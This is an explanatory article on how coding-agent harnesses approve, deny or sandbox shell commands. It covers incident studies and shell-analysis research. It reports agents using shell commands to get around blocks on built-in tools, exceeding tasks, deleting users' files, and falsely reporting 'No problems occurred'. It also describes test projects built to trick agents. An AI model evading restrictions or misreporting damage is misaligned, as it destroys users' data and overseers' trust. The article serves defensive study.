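# Coding agents' shell commands outside the working directory: undo, approval and denial

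## What happens when a coding agent runs a shell command?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, test and repair software. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it by reading files, editing them and running commands, often for many steps without further input. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the editor Cursor. These agents commonly run in a project folder on the user's machine, and they do much of their work through the shell, the program that accepts typed commands such as `git status` and starts other programs to carry them out.

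A command that starts in the project folder can change files outside it. Some of those changes are easy to undo and some are permanent, so the people who build and configure coding agents have to choose which commands to run immediately, which to hold for the user's approval and which to refuse. That choice depends on what happens after the model writes a command and before the command changes any files.

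### The agent loop

The model takes in text and produces text, but has no direct access to files. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and applies the permission rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense, with Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the permissions in force, and the working directory, which is the project folder where the user started the agent. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text. Codex's shell tool takes a command and, optionally, a directory to run it in and a time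 limit. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in the project's README file, and the model calls the shell tool with `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

At this point the command has not run. The harness checks the call against its rules and can still refuse it or ask the user about it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. An instruction in the prompt influences what the model attempts, but not what the harness allows.

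If the call passes, the harness runs the command in a new operating-system process. It then adds the command's printed output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. In Bolin's example, this is how the model receives the text of the README. The model can then make another call, and the cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times in one turn, until the model writes a message instead of a tool call.

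The model receives what a command prints, not a record of what it did. A command that deletes a thousand files may print nothing. The model also doesn't receive long output in full. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code passes on roughly 30,000 characters of a successful result by default. If the output is longer, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model the file's path and a short preview.

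### Built-in tools and the shell tool

Harnesses let the model reach files through built-in tools and a shell tool. Each built-in tool does one job, such as reading a file, replacing a passage of text or searching a folder, using code that is part of the harness. The shell tool accepts any command line. All six major harnesses compared in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offer both.

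With a built-in tool, the harness has the exact path before it opens any file. Claude Code's Edit tool takes a file path, the old text and the new text. The harness checks the path against the user's rules, and it refuses the edit if the old text does not appear in the file exactly as given. If the path is a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file, Claude Code checks both the link and its target. An allow rule applies only when both match, and a deny rule applies when either does, so the model cannot use a link inside the project to reach a forbidden private key outside it.

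Five of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared use this control to treat files outside the project more strictly than files inside it. Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refuse built-in access to outside files, Claude Code and OpenCode ask the user, and Codex asks before reads and refuses writes. Cursor allows both reads and writes.

None of this applies to the shell tool. When the model calls `python build.py`, the harness starts Python, which then opens files itself. The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, describes the built-in tools and the shell as two paths to the same files and warns that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Claude Code applies its path rules to some file commands that it recognises in a shell line, but Anthropic acknowledges that the rules do not cover arbitrary programs that open files themselves. According to a UT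 Austin lecture, permission rules in general can stop a shell command from starting but do not constrain what it does once it is running.

An agent without a shell tool would avoid the problem but lose most of its usefulness. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, while software work needs compilers, test runners, version control and whatever else the project uses. Zhong and colleagues note that some recent work even argues for agents with little more than a shell.

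*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that has five separate safety layers because its model can run arbitrary shell commands. These layers include instructions in the prompt, approval rules, a list of dangerous command patterns, and scripts that let the user veto a call.

### Why the working directory is not a boundary

Every running program has a working directory, the folder it uses to interpret relative file names. If a shell starts in `/home/ana/shop`, the command `rm notes.txt` deletes `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt`. The same shell can also run `rm /home/ana/notes.txt`, which deletes a file one level up, because the working directory doesn't restrict which files a command can delete.

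The shell runs under the account of the person who started the agent, and so, ordinarily, does every program the shell starts. Each time one of these programs opens a file, the operating system checks the account against the file's permissions. This check is the same whether a person typed the command or a model wrote it. A command from an agent can therefore usually read the keys the user needs to log in to other machines, alter another project, or empty the documents folder. It cannot change files that only an administrator may change unless the user has given the agent administrator rights.

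Harnesses keep track of the working directory, but this doesn't by itself confine commands to it. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process. If a command moves to a folder outside the permitted directories, Claude Code starts the next command back in the project folder and adds a note to the output. This reset doesn't prevent or undo anything the earlier command did outside those directories.

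Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode comes closer to a real check. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode the harness runs common file commands such as `mv` and `cp` without prompting the user if their paths are inside the working directory or another folder the user has added, and prompts for paths elsewhere. This works because the harness recognises a handful of commands and can read the paths written in them. An arbitrary program's command line doesn't list the paths the program will access.

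Many commands access files outside the project folder for good reason. Zhong and colleagues point to programs that read the user's configuration files, package managers that write to shared directories, and people who work across several folders. Claude Code also reads the shell's startup file in the user's home folder at the start of a session, so that the user's shortcuts work in the agent's commands.

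### What a package install touches

The command `npm install` downloads the libraries on which a JavaScript project depends. It is about as routine as a command can be. On Linux or macOS, with ordinary settings, it involves these files:

| Place | What `npm install` reads | What `npm install` writes |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | `package.json`, which lists the dependencies; `package-lock.json`, which fixes their versions; a project `.npmrc`, if there is one | the libraries, in `node_modules`; often an updated `package-lock.json`; `package.json` too, if the command names a new library |
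| Home folder | `~/.npmrc`, the user's settings; packages already in the cache under `~/.npm` | newly downloaded packages in the cache; log files |
| System folders | the npm program and the software it runs on; machine-wide settings | normally nothing, unless the command asks for a machine-wide install |

The command has legitimate reasons to access files outside the project folder. The settings file in the home folder may hold the access token needed to download from a company's private package collection. The cache keeps a copy of each package so that it doesn't have to be downloaded again for the next project. A strict ban on access outside the project folder would prevent the command from even starting, since npm itself is usually installed elsewhere.

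Installing a package can also run code. Some packages include scripts that the package manager runs during installation, for instance to compile a component. Unless a setting turns them off, these scripts run under the user's account. Zhong and colleagues give an example from the programming language Rust, in which `cargo build` runs the build script of a malicious dependency. The script reads the user's login key and modifies the shell configuration, both outside the project, while the build appears ordinary.

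### Before-images and recovery

Whether such a change can be undone depends on what someone saved beforehand. The saved state is called a before-image, a term from database recovery. Before a database changes an account balance from 100 to 80, it writes the old value, the before-image, to a log. If the transaction fails halfway, the recovery procedure restores 100 from the log. Many databases also log the new value, the after-image, so that they can redo a finished change lost in a crash.

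For a file, the procedure takes three lines:

```
cp settings.txt settings.before       # save the before-image
echo "port=9090" > settings.txt       # change the file
cp settings.before settings.txt       # restore the old contents
```

The copy has to come before the second line runs, because a later copy would preserve only the new contents. If the second line had created a new file, the before-image would record that the file didn't exist, and restoring would mean deleting the file.

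Claude Code copies a file before one of its own editing tools changes it, so the user can later return the files to their state at an earlier prompt. According to Anthropic, the harness keeps these copies for the 100 most recent prompts in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Changes made through the shell are mostly not covered. For example, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, a rewind does not undo an in-place edit made with `sed -i` unless one of the editing tools had also modified that file in the main conversation. This is because an Edit call names the file to copy, whereas a shell command may change files that appear nowhere in its text.

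A command is recoverable if its effects can be reversed using something the system has saved or could practically save. Otherwise it is unrecoverable. Deleting a small text file is recoverable because a harness could copy the file first. If the harness makes no copy, the user may lose the file, but that is a flaw in the harness rather than a property of the command. Sending a password to a stranger's computer is unrecoverable. The user's file is still intact, and restoring a backup would not remove the password from the stranger's computer. What counts as practical is not always clear. A harness could in principle copy a full two-terabyte disk before running a command, but few laptops have room for the copy.

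### Possible responses to a proposed command

When a harness receives a shell command from the model, it can respond in several ways. It can allow the command, running it immediately without asking for approval. It can pause the command until a person approves or rejects it. It can deny the command without asking and tell the agent it was refused. It can confine the command to a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what the command and the programs it starts can reach. Or it can stage the command's file changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

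Written rules often determine whether a command is allowed, paused or denied. OpenAI's Codex lets users assign one of three decisions to commands that begin with particular words: allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Claude Code has equivalent allow, ask and deny rules, and a deny rule overrides the other two.

A paused command waits for a person to respond, and in Claude Code it waits indefinitely. After a denial, the agent continues immediately and may try another approach. The user can override some denials. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most shell commands in place of the user, who can usually find a command it blocked and approve a retry. A deny rule is a hard denial, which the user can't override by giving the agent approval. It applies in every mode, and a user who wants to run the command must change the settings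 or run it personally.

Claude Code's response to the same `npm install` therefore depends on the mode. If the user has set no rule for the command and there is no sandbox, Claude Code pauses it in Manual mode. It also pauses it in `acceptEdits`, because npm is not one of the file commands that mode covers. In `dontAsk`, a mode for unattended runs, it denies the command. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, the classifier's default rules allow the install if the project's own files declare the dependencies.

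## What damage have agents done outside the working directory?

Users and security researchers have published hundreds of reports of coding agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 of them, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, in what they call the first systematic study of the problem. Most are issues filed on GitHub (205), where many developers store code and report faults. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other agents for the remaining 35.

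The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action and removed duplicate reports of the same event. A few duplicates may remain, since two entries describe Google's Antigravity agent emptying a D: drive with the same Windows command.

The reports fall into three groups. In 158 incidents, an agent did confirmed harm. In 49 exploits, someone demonstrated a way to attack the user through the agent. The other 83 are weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm.

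The researchers first read 100 of the reports and worked out categories for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. They don't report how often the two sets of labels agreed, so it is hard to judge how much the percentages would change if other people repeated the labelling.

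### Harm, awareness and recovery

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row below excludes reports that lacked the relevant information, so the number of reports varies by row.

| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | overwrote or corrupted files, 44%; deleted files, 39%; leaked secrets, 17% |
| Where the harm fell | inside the project, 58%; system files, 15%; the user's other files, 14%; secrets outside the project, 13% |
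| How the agent reacted | carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 68%; acknowledged the harm and apologised, 21%; gave a false account, 11% |
| When the user noticed | immediately, 83%; later, 10%; not at all, 8% |
| What the user could recover | everything, easily, 31%; data that took substantial effort to restore, 29%; only part of it, 17%; nothing, 23% |

Harm outside the project appears in 42% of the reports. Some of it came from ordinary maintenance. One agent corrupted the settings file while installing an add-on that would give it more tools, then deleted the file. The user lost all the server configurations and access tokens stored there. Another agent tried to fix a missing header file and removed all the build tools. A third printed three credential files from the home folder into the conversation, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords.

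In one of the reports, Anthropic's general-purpose agent Cowork destroyed 110 legal documents that the user kept in iCloud, Apple's online storage. The agent copied the local files before deleting the originals, as the before-image procedure requires, but the local files were empty placeholders for documents stored online, so the copies contained nothing.

In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it showed no sign of having registered the damage, which matters for any design that relies on the agent to report its own mistakes. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Such oversights are unsurprising because a successful deletion usually prints nothing for the model to read.

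Zhong and colleagues classify the 40% of cases that ended in partial or total loss as unrecoverable, based on what the user could get back afterwards. But a before-image, a copy made before the command runs, could have reversed many of these losses. It would have saved the day's work that one user lost because it was not yet in Git, which records successive versions of a project. The 40% figure therefore shows how often existing protection failed the user, but overstates how often protection was impossible.

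### Why the reports give no accident rate

Calculating how often agents cause damage requires the number of commands they ran, or at least the number of sessions, and public complaints include neither. Zhong and colleagues put the users of coding agents in the millions, but they have no count of the commands that ran without incident or the accidents that nobody reported. The 97 reports on Claude Code and 28 on Copilot also don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the difference could come from the number of users, the length of their sessions, or where each company's customers complain.

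Which cases get reported also affects the percentages. A user who restores a file with a single Git command has little reason to report the loss, so permanent losses probably make up a larger share of the reports than of all accidents. Silent leaks are likely under-represented, because a user who never learns of a leak can't report it. The 83% of users who noticed immediately are mostly people who noticed enough to complain. Also, 49 of the 207 cases are demonstrated attacks rather than accidents, which may raise the share of leaked secrets.

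The reports are better evidence of how things go wrong. Zhong and colleagues identify the model as a cause in 168 of the 290, alongside failures of filters, sandboxes and user approval. The model's most common fault, in 130 reports, was an action that didn't match what the user wanted. In 76 of these the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 50 it did more than the task required. In 27 it interpreted the task correctly but used the tool incorrectly (a report can fall under more than one heading). The three incidents below most resemble this last group. In each, the agent was trying to delete something disposable and deleted something else.

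### The directory named "~"

In a Unix shell, the character `~` at the start of a word stands for the user's home directory. The shell replaces it with the full path before it starts the program, unless the character is in quotation marks or has something in front of it:

```
echo ~       # prints /home/ana
echo '~'     # prints ~
echo ./~     # prints ./~
```

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a GitHub issue of 28 November 2025 in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory named `~`. The agent later tried to remove it with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation, but didn't put the name in quotation marks. The shell therefore replaced `~` with the path of the user's home directory, and `rm` deleted that directory instead.

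The agent had picked the right thing to delete and a suitable program for deleting it. But the quoting failed, so `rm` received only the path of the home directory instead of the name the agent had written.

Docker uses the case to promote the sandboxes it sells for coding agents. It doesn't say whether the user recovered anything. The Japanese trade site @IT also reports the case, but only by summarising Docker's account, so it adds no independent evidence. Zhong and colleagues include what seems to be the same event, although they describe the item as a file rather than a directory.

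A few days later, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. This incident is better known and easy to confuse with the earlier one. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation Claude gave the user. The command listed three project folders and then `~/`, the home directory. The model had added the home directory itself to the list and was not trying to remove an oddly named directory, so quoting the path would have prevented the loss only by accident.

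### 48,218 files behind Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. For the last, the agent had to remove the old test environment, called the "mirror", and build a new one.

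The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder entry that looks like a normal folder but leads to another folder on the same computer. These ones led to the developer's live files. With invented names, the arrangement looked like this:

```
mirror\
  report.py                   # an ordinary file, safe to delete
  data\  ->  C:\live\data     # a junction to the real project
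```

A program that deletes a folder normally goes through its entries one at a time, deleting each file and repeating the process inside each subfolder. When it reaches a junction, it must instead remove the junction and leave the folder that the junction points to untouched.

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. That script followed the junctions and deleted files in the directories they linked to. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

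The agent had written a check for links into the script, but the check failed, and accounts differ on why. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, says the script guarded against symbolic links, and that Windows treats a junction as a different kind of object. TechRadar reports that the script protected only the junction folders themselves and treated any folders nested below them as safe to delete. Claude Code's own editing tools also check for links, but that check doesn't cover a script the agent writes and runs through the shell.

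None of these reports gives the folder where the developer started Claude Code, so the live files may have been inside the working directory. But they were outside the folder the script was supposed to empty, and a junction can lead out of a project in the same way.

Git should have limited the loss, but the script deleted three parts of `.git`, the hidden folder inside the project where Git keeps its records: `objects`, which holds the contents of saved files, `refs`, which identifies the latest saved states, and `logs`, which records earlier ones. Git's index, a list of the files it tracks, survived with 7,221 paths, so Git could still list the missing files but could not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local repository is not an independent backup, because one operation can destroy both the files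 and their history. Zhong and colleagues list a report of an earlier case in which Claude Code ran a deletion from the top of a project instead of its build folder and destroyed the `.git` folder along with more than 76 commits, or saved states, that existed nowhere else.

This time the agent noticed the damage. It told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something", and described what it had done, but the script had already finished. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows' built-in snapshots, but none of the news reports mentions the developer getting the files back. In an archived copy of the post, the developer admitted to not using GitHub properly. Doing so would have kept a second copy of the files on another computer.

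All of this comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which drew more than 1,400 responses in five days and has since disappeared from the site. The news reports all draw on that post, so their agreement on the numbers doesn't confirm them. The mechanism is plausible and the details are unusually specific, but no outsider appears to have examined the machine or the logs.

### A safety test that deleted the home directory

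A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had been trying to prevent this kind of accident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, his agents kept leaving unwanted files in `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete it when the agent finished. Fable suggested extra code to detect agents that were still running, but Guillemot found the result too complicated.

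Because the script would delete files permanently, Fable started a second copy of itself to check the work for faults. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched to Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` or the user's home directory. The safeguard correctly identified both as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the home directory.

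The cause was a variable, a name under which a program stores a value. The test used the same variable name for the folder it was checking and for the folder it would delete at the end. In outline, and not in the actual code:

```
target = home directory
check that the safeguard refuses to delete target    # it does
delete target                                        # meant for the test's own files
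```

The safeguard worked, but the cleanup step evidently deleted the folder without going through the safeguard. A person reading only the last line would see a routine instruction to remove test files, which was dangerous only because of the value stored earlier.

Tom's Hardware speculates that the switch to a weaker model contributed, since Fable might have caught the mistake. Nobody reports having given Fable the same test, and stronger models make comparable mistakes. The same month, a Reddit user described asking Opus 5 for a backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced backup and deleted it.

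Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the folder, which held 700 GB of data, including a week's work. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of the data from Git, the package manager Nix and the logs of his agent sessions.

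## Why does a command's text not show what it will change?

A harness checks a shell command using the text the model wrote. But which files the command changes also depends on variable values, the current directory, links on the disk, the contents of any script it starts, and what other programs do in the meantime. This is why the command that erased Sebastien Guillemot's home directory could look like routine cleanup.

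### How the shell rewrites a command

Before the shell starts a program, it rewrites the command line. It replaces `~` with the home directory, `$NAME` with the value of a variable, `$(...)` with the output of the command inside the brackets, and a wildcard such as `*.log` with the names of the matching files. The program receives only the result. In a folder containing `a.log` and `b.log`, `rm *.log` becomes `rm a.log b.log`.

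To predict what a command will change, a checker needs to know the state of the shell and the disk when the command runs. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues describe the same obstacle when analysing scripts beforehand to make them run faster. They analyse the script while it runs instead.

Suppose a model wants to clear out old build files in `/home/ana/shop` and writes a script that ends with this line:

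```
rm -rf "$OUT"/*
```

What the line deletes depends on the value of `OUT` when the shell reaches it:

| Value of `OUT` | Paths that `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/build` | `/home/ana/shop/build/app.js` and the other entries in that folder | the old build files |
| empty, or never set | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and the other top-level folders | everything in them that the user's account may delete |
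| `/home/ana/photos`, because an earlier step of the script used the same name | `/home/ana/photos/2019` and the other entries in that folder | the user's photos |

The quotation marks keep a path with spaces in one piece, but they don't help when the variable is empty.

In 2015, an empty variable caused a faulty updater for Steam, Valve's game store, to wipe the files of several Linux users. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) traces the bug. The script worked out its own folder from the path used to start it and saved the result in `STEAMROOT`. If someone started the script from inside its folder, without a path, the step that entered the folder failed and printed nothing, so `STEAMROOT` was empty. Some 340 lines later, the script deleted everything under `"$STEAMROOT/"*`, which by then meant everything under `/`.

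A command can also do different things depending on what is already on the disk. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) gives the example of a script that sorts photos by year. Its `mv` command is meant to move each photo into a folder named after the year, but the user hasn't created the folders. If there is no folder called `2019`, `mv` renames the first photo from that year to `2019`, and the next one overwrites it. If the folder exists, the same command works as intended.

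### Directories, links and scripts

What a relative path refers to depends on the shell's current directory. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, the shell runs `rm` even if `cd` fails, so if there is no `build` directory, `rm` empties the directory the shell was already in. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` prevents this, because `rm` then runs only if `cd` succeeds.

Anthropic's Claude Code checks for some of these cases. In Manual mode, it prompts the user when a command changes directory and then writes output to a file, if it can't determine which directory the file would end up in. It also prompts when a command changes to another directory and runs Git there, because Git may run scripts stored in that directory.

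Links cause a similar problem for paths that look complete. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* gives the example of `/repo/exports/latest`, which appears to be inside the permitted folder `/repo`. If `latest` is a link to `/private/payroll`, a check that compares only the text will allow access to the payroll files. Claude Code avoids this in its editing tools by following the link before comparing. That works for a path written in the command, but not for links that a program comes across later, such as the junctions in the deleted test environment.

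A command that runs a script or build file may contain no paths. For example, `make package` runs the program `make`, which follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. Those instructions may call a script, which may call another.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents notice such hidden effects. They built 11 small projects, each with an ordinary-looking command for a job such as cleaning up build files or checking code style. Each command also did damage, for example by deleting source files. The destructive code was in a single readable script in three projects, behind a Makefile or a chain of scripts in five, and in a compiled program without source code in the other three.

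Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user every time because its sandbox had stopped the command, but its question showed only the command, not its effects.

The researchers designed these projects to trick agents, so the results don't show how often agents cause such damage in normal work. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also no longer the newest. Still, Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI all ran the three readable scripts without preventing the damage, even though each of these projects had fewer than 30 lines of code and reading the script first would have revealed the problem.

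A correct check can also go out of date before the command runs, because another agent, a file-syncing program or the user may replace a folder with a link. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. When one of Claude Code's own file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place. The harness can't do this for a shell command, because a different program opens the files. Pausing for approval lengthens the time between the check and the run, so a command may wait an hour and then run on files that have changed.

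### Why no checker can predict every effect

A more thorough checker could keep track of variables, follow links and read scripts. But there is a proven limit to what it could achieve. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can always tell whether a program would delete `/home/ana/notes.txt`. Give it this program, in which P is any other program:

```
run P to the end, without letting it touch any files
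delete /home/ana/notes.txt
```

The deletion happens only if P finishes. A checker that always predicted the deletion correctly would therefore also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist. The same argument applies to any other effect.

The proof rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes answers "unknown". Many everyday commands are simple enough to analyse completely. In practice, missing information is often the bigger obstacle. If a command downloads a script and runs it, the command's effects depend on a file that hasn't been downloaded yet.

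A command can also have many possible outcomes. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues note that `rm a b c` can fail to delete any combination of the three files, so it has eight possible results. Ten such commands in a row have more than a billion.

An analyser also needs to know what each program does. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) divides a script into the external programs it runs and the shell code that connects them. Software can analyse the connecting code fully, but the programs may be black boxes. Researchers therefore write descriptions of common commands, stating what must be true before each one runs and what will be true afterwards. According to *Caruca* (2025), an earlier analyser called Shseer depends critically on a complete description of every command. Caruca produces such descriptions automatically by running commands and recording how the files change. That works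 for standard tools, but a script that an agent has just written has no description yet.

### What static analysis can find

There is little research on static analysis of shell code, which means analysing it without running it, considering how widely people use the shell. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) argued that tools first needed an exact definition of what shell code means, and supplied one as a working shell that can simulate its interactions with the operating system. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) counts an analyser called ABash among the few earlier attempts. ABash found bugs in open-source scripts, but it may miss bugs and give false warnings.

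ShellCheck, the most widely used tool, looks for suspicious patterns in the text. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two attempted repairs of the Steam script. One deletes the folder's contents only if the folder is not `/`, and the other only if it is. The two scripts differ by a single character, the `!` in `!=`. ShellCheck recognises neither that the first is safe nor that the second is certain to do harm.

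SaSh, the analyser that Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues built, simulates the script instead. Each variable holds a symbol for all the values it could have. Where the script can branch, SaSh follows both branches and records what must be true for each. In the Steam script, `STEAMROOT` is a real folder in one branch and empty in the other. At the deletion, SaSh checks whether either branch could remove something critical, and it reports the one that would delete `/*`. Analysing the full 450-line script takes 4.8 seconds.

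The researchers tested SaSh on 61 scripts with 116 known bugs. SaSh found 115 of them and gave no false warnings on the repaired versions, while ShellCheck found 42. The researchers chose which faults SaSh looks for by studying these same scripts, so it would probably do less well on unfamiliar ones. But it has found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes.

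SaSh gives so few false warnings because it assumes that commands succeed unless the script itself deals with failure, and it reports only faults that would occur even under favourable conditions. Almost any script could do damage under some strange set of conditions, so a tool that warned about all of them would flag nearly everything. SaSh's approach suits a developer who is looking for bugs, but the absence of a warning doesn't establish that a command is safe for a harness to run without asking. Analysis of the script also can't show whether the user wanted a deletion, since a command that deletes `/home/ana/photos` can be free of bugs even if the user wanted to keep the photos.

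### What a cautious check can settle

A harness can instead approve only what it can prove harmless and treat everything else as unknown. *shell_risk.rs*, the published source code of one such checker, sorts commands into four levels:

| Level | Which commands | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| Safe read | known commands that only read or display, such as `ls` and `cat`, and combinations of them | safe to approve automatically |
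| Bounded write | familiar build and test commands, such as `cargo test` | writes expected only in the project's build and cache folders |
| Needs approval | everything else, including anything the checker can't parse | not proven safe |
| Blocked | a short list of catastrophes, such as recursively deleting `/usr` | refused before the command starts |

The checker approves a command automatically only if it can parse the whole line, which it can't do when the line contains wildcards, output redirections or `$(...)`. It blocks a command if it finds a dangerous part, even if it can't parse the rest. Unusual commands therefore need approval, and the checker refuses only commands it recognises as catastrophic.

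The second level rests on the assumption that commands such as `npm test` write only to build folders. The command's text doesn't show whether this is true, because the command runs whatever the project's files specify. The assumption is acceptable here because the commands run in a disposable sandbox.

Claude Code has a similar list of read-only commands that it normally runs without asking, including `ls`, `grep` and the forms of `git` that only read. In Manual mode it prompts when it can't fully parse a command, and it always prompts when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. Keeping such a list correct takes continual work. For example, version 2.1.290 added a check for certain forms of `ps`, a command that lists running programs, because one option also prints environment variables, which often hold passwords.

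According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats a deletion like the one in the example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, as a removal from the root of the disk, because the variable might be empty. No allow rule can approve it. This catches the Steam bug, but it also stops the command when the variable has the right value.

### How allow-lists and deny-lists match

When a harness can't prove a command safe, it applies its rules, most of which compare text. A prefix rule matches any command that starts with particular words. A wildcard rule can use `*` anywhere to stand for any text, so `git * main` matches `git push origin main`. Regular expressions allow more precise patterns, such as `^git (status|diff)$`, which matches only `git status` and `git diff`.

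Zhong and colleagues compared the rules for shell commands in six harnesses:

| Harness | Built-in rules | How the user's own rules match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | wildcard |
| Codex CLI | 120 | prefix |
| OpenCode | 10 | wildcard |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | regular expression |
| Cursor | none | wildcard, for allow rules only |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | regular expression, with no "ask" rules |

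These figures were published in September 2026 without a date for the counts. The experiments used Claude Code 2.1.45, whereas Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 refers to version 2.1.292, so the built-in rules may well have changed. Claude Code still uses wildcards for the user's own rules. The counts are also a poor measure of how much protection a harness gives, since one broad rule can cover more than fifty narrow ones do.

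A small difference in a rule's pattern can change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `ls *` matches `ls src` but not `lsof`, an unrelated program, because the pattern includes a space. Without the space, `ls*` matches both. Similarly, `git log *` covers one Git operation, while `git *` covers all of them, including those that delete work.

A wildcard in a command rule doesn't limit paths. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* explains that the asterisk in its command rules deliberately matches slashes, because otherwise `ls *` would not cover `ls -al /xxx`. An asterisk in a Claude Code file rule stops at the next slash, so a user who knows one kind of rule can easily misjudge the other.

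One line may contain several commands joined by `&&`, `;` or `|`. Claude Code splits the line and checks each part. It runs the line without asking only if every part is allowed, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. If the user has allowed `npm test` but not `git push`, Claude Code still asks before running `npm test && git push`. When matching rules, it also removes some prefixes that don't change which program runs, so a rule for `npm test *` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`.

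In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides ask and allow rules, and an ask rule overrides an allow rule, even when the overridden rule is more specific. If the user denies `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists files, the harness still refuses `aws s3 ls`. This makes a deny rule dependable, but users can't forbid a whole program and then permit one harmless use of it.

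### What the filters missed

Zhong and colleagues found failures of these protections throughout their 290 reports. In 77, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on the built-in tools. Typically, the harness blocked a built-in tool from reading, changing or deleting a file, and the agent then did so with an ordinary shell command.

In another 52 reports, a filter examined the shell command but missed its effect. Many different commands can produce the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete. Allow-lists are also unreliable, because one program can do many different things depending on its arguments. In some of the reports, attackers used the arguments of a permitted command to write files or run their own code.

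The two groups can overlap and, like the study's other figures, they aren't failure rates. But both patterns follow directly from matching text, and Anthropic draws the same conclusion about its own product, warning in its documentation that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A deny-list that misses a dangerous command may let it run, whereas an allow-list that misses a harmless one causes an unnecessary prompt. An allow-list is therefore the safer default as long as its rules are narrow, but most users create these rules by clicking through prompts rather than writing them carefully in advance.

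### Why "don't ask again" rules fit badly

Many approval prompts include an option to remember the answer. If the user chooses it, the harness has to turn one approved command into a rule for future commands, but the approval doesn't show which parts of the command mattered to the user.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in `../foo`, a file one level above the project folder. Codex writes a short script that checks whether the file exists, edits it in place with `sed -i` and searches for the result. The approval prompt shows the whole script and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

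The user has seen one replacement in one file, but the saved rule covers any change that `sed -i` can make to any file it can reach, so it is much too broad. It is also too narrow, because the user gets another prompt if the agent makes the same replacement with a different program.

A user might want to allow text replacements in a particular file. A rule that matches only the words at the start of a command can't express this, because it can't specify the file or the kind of change.

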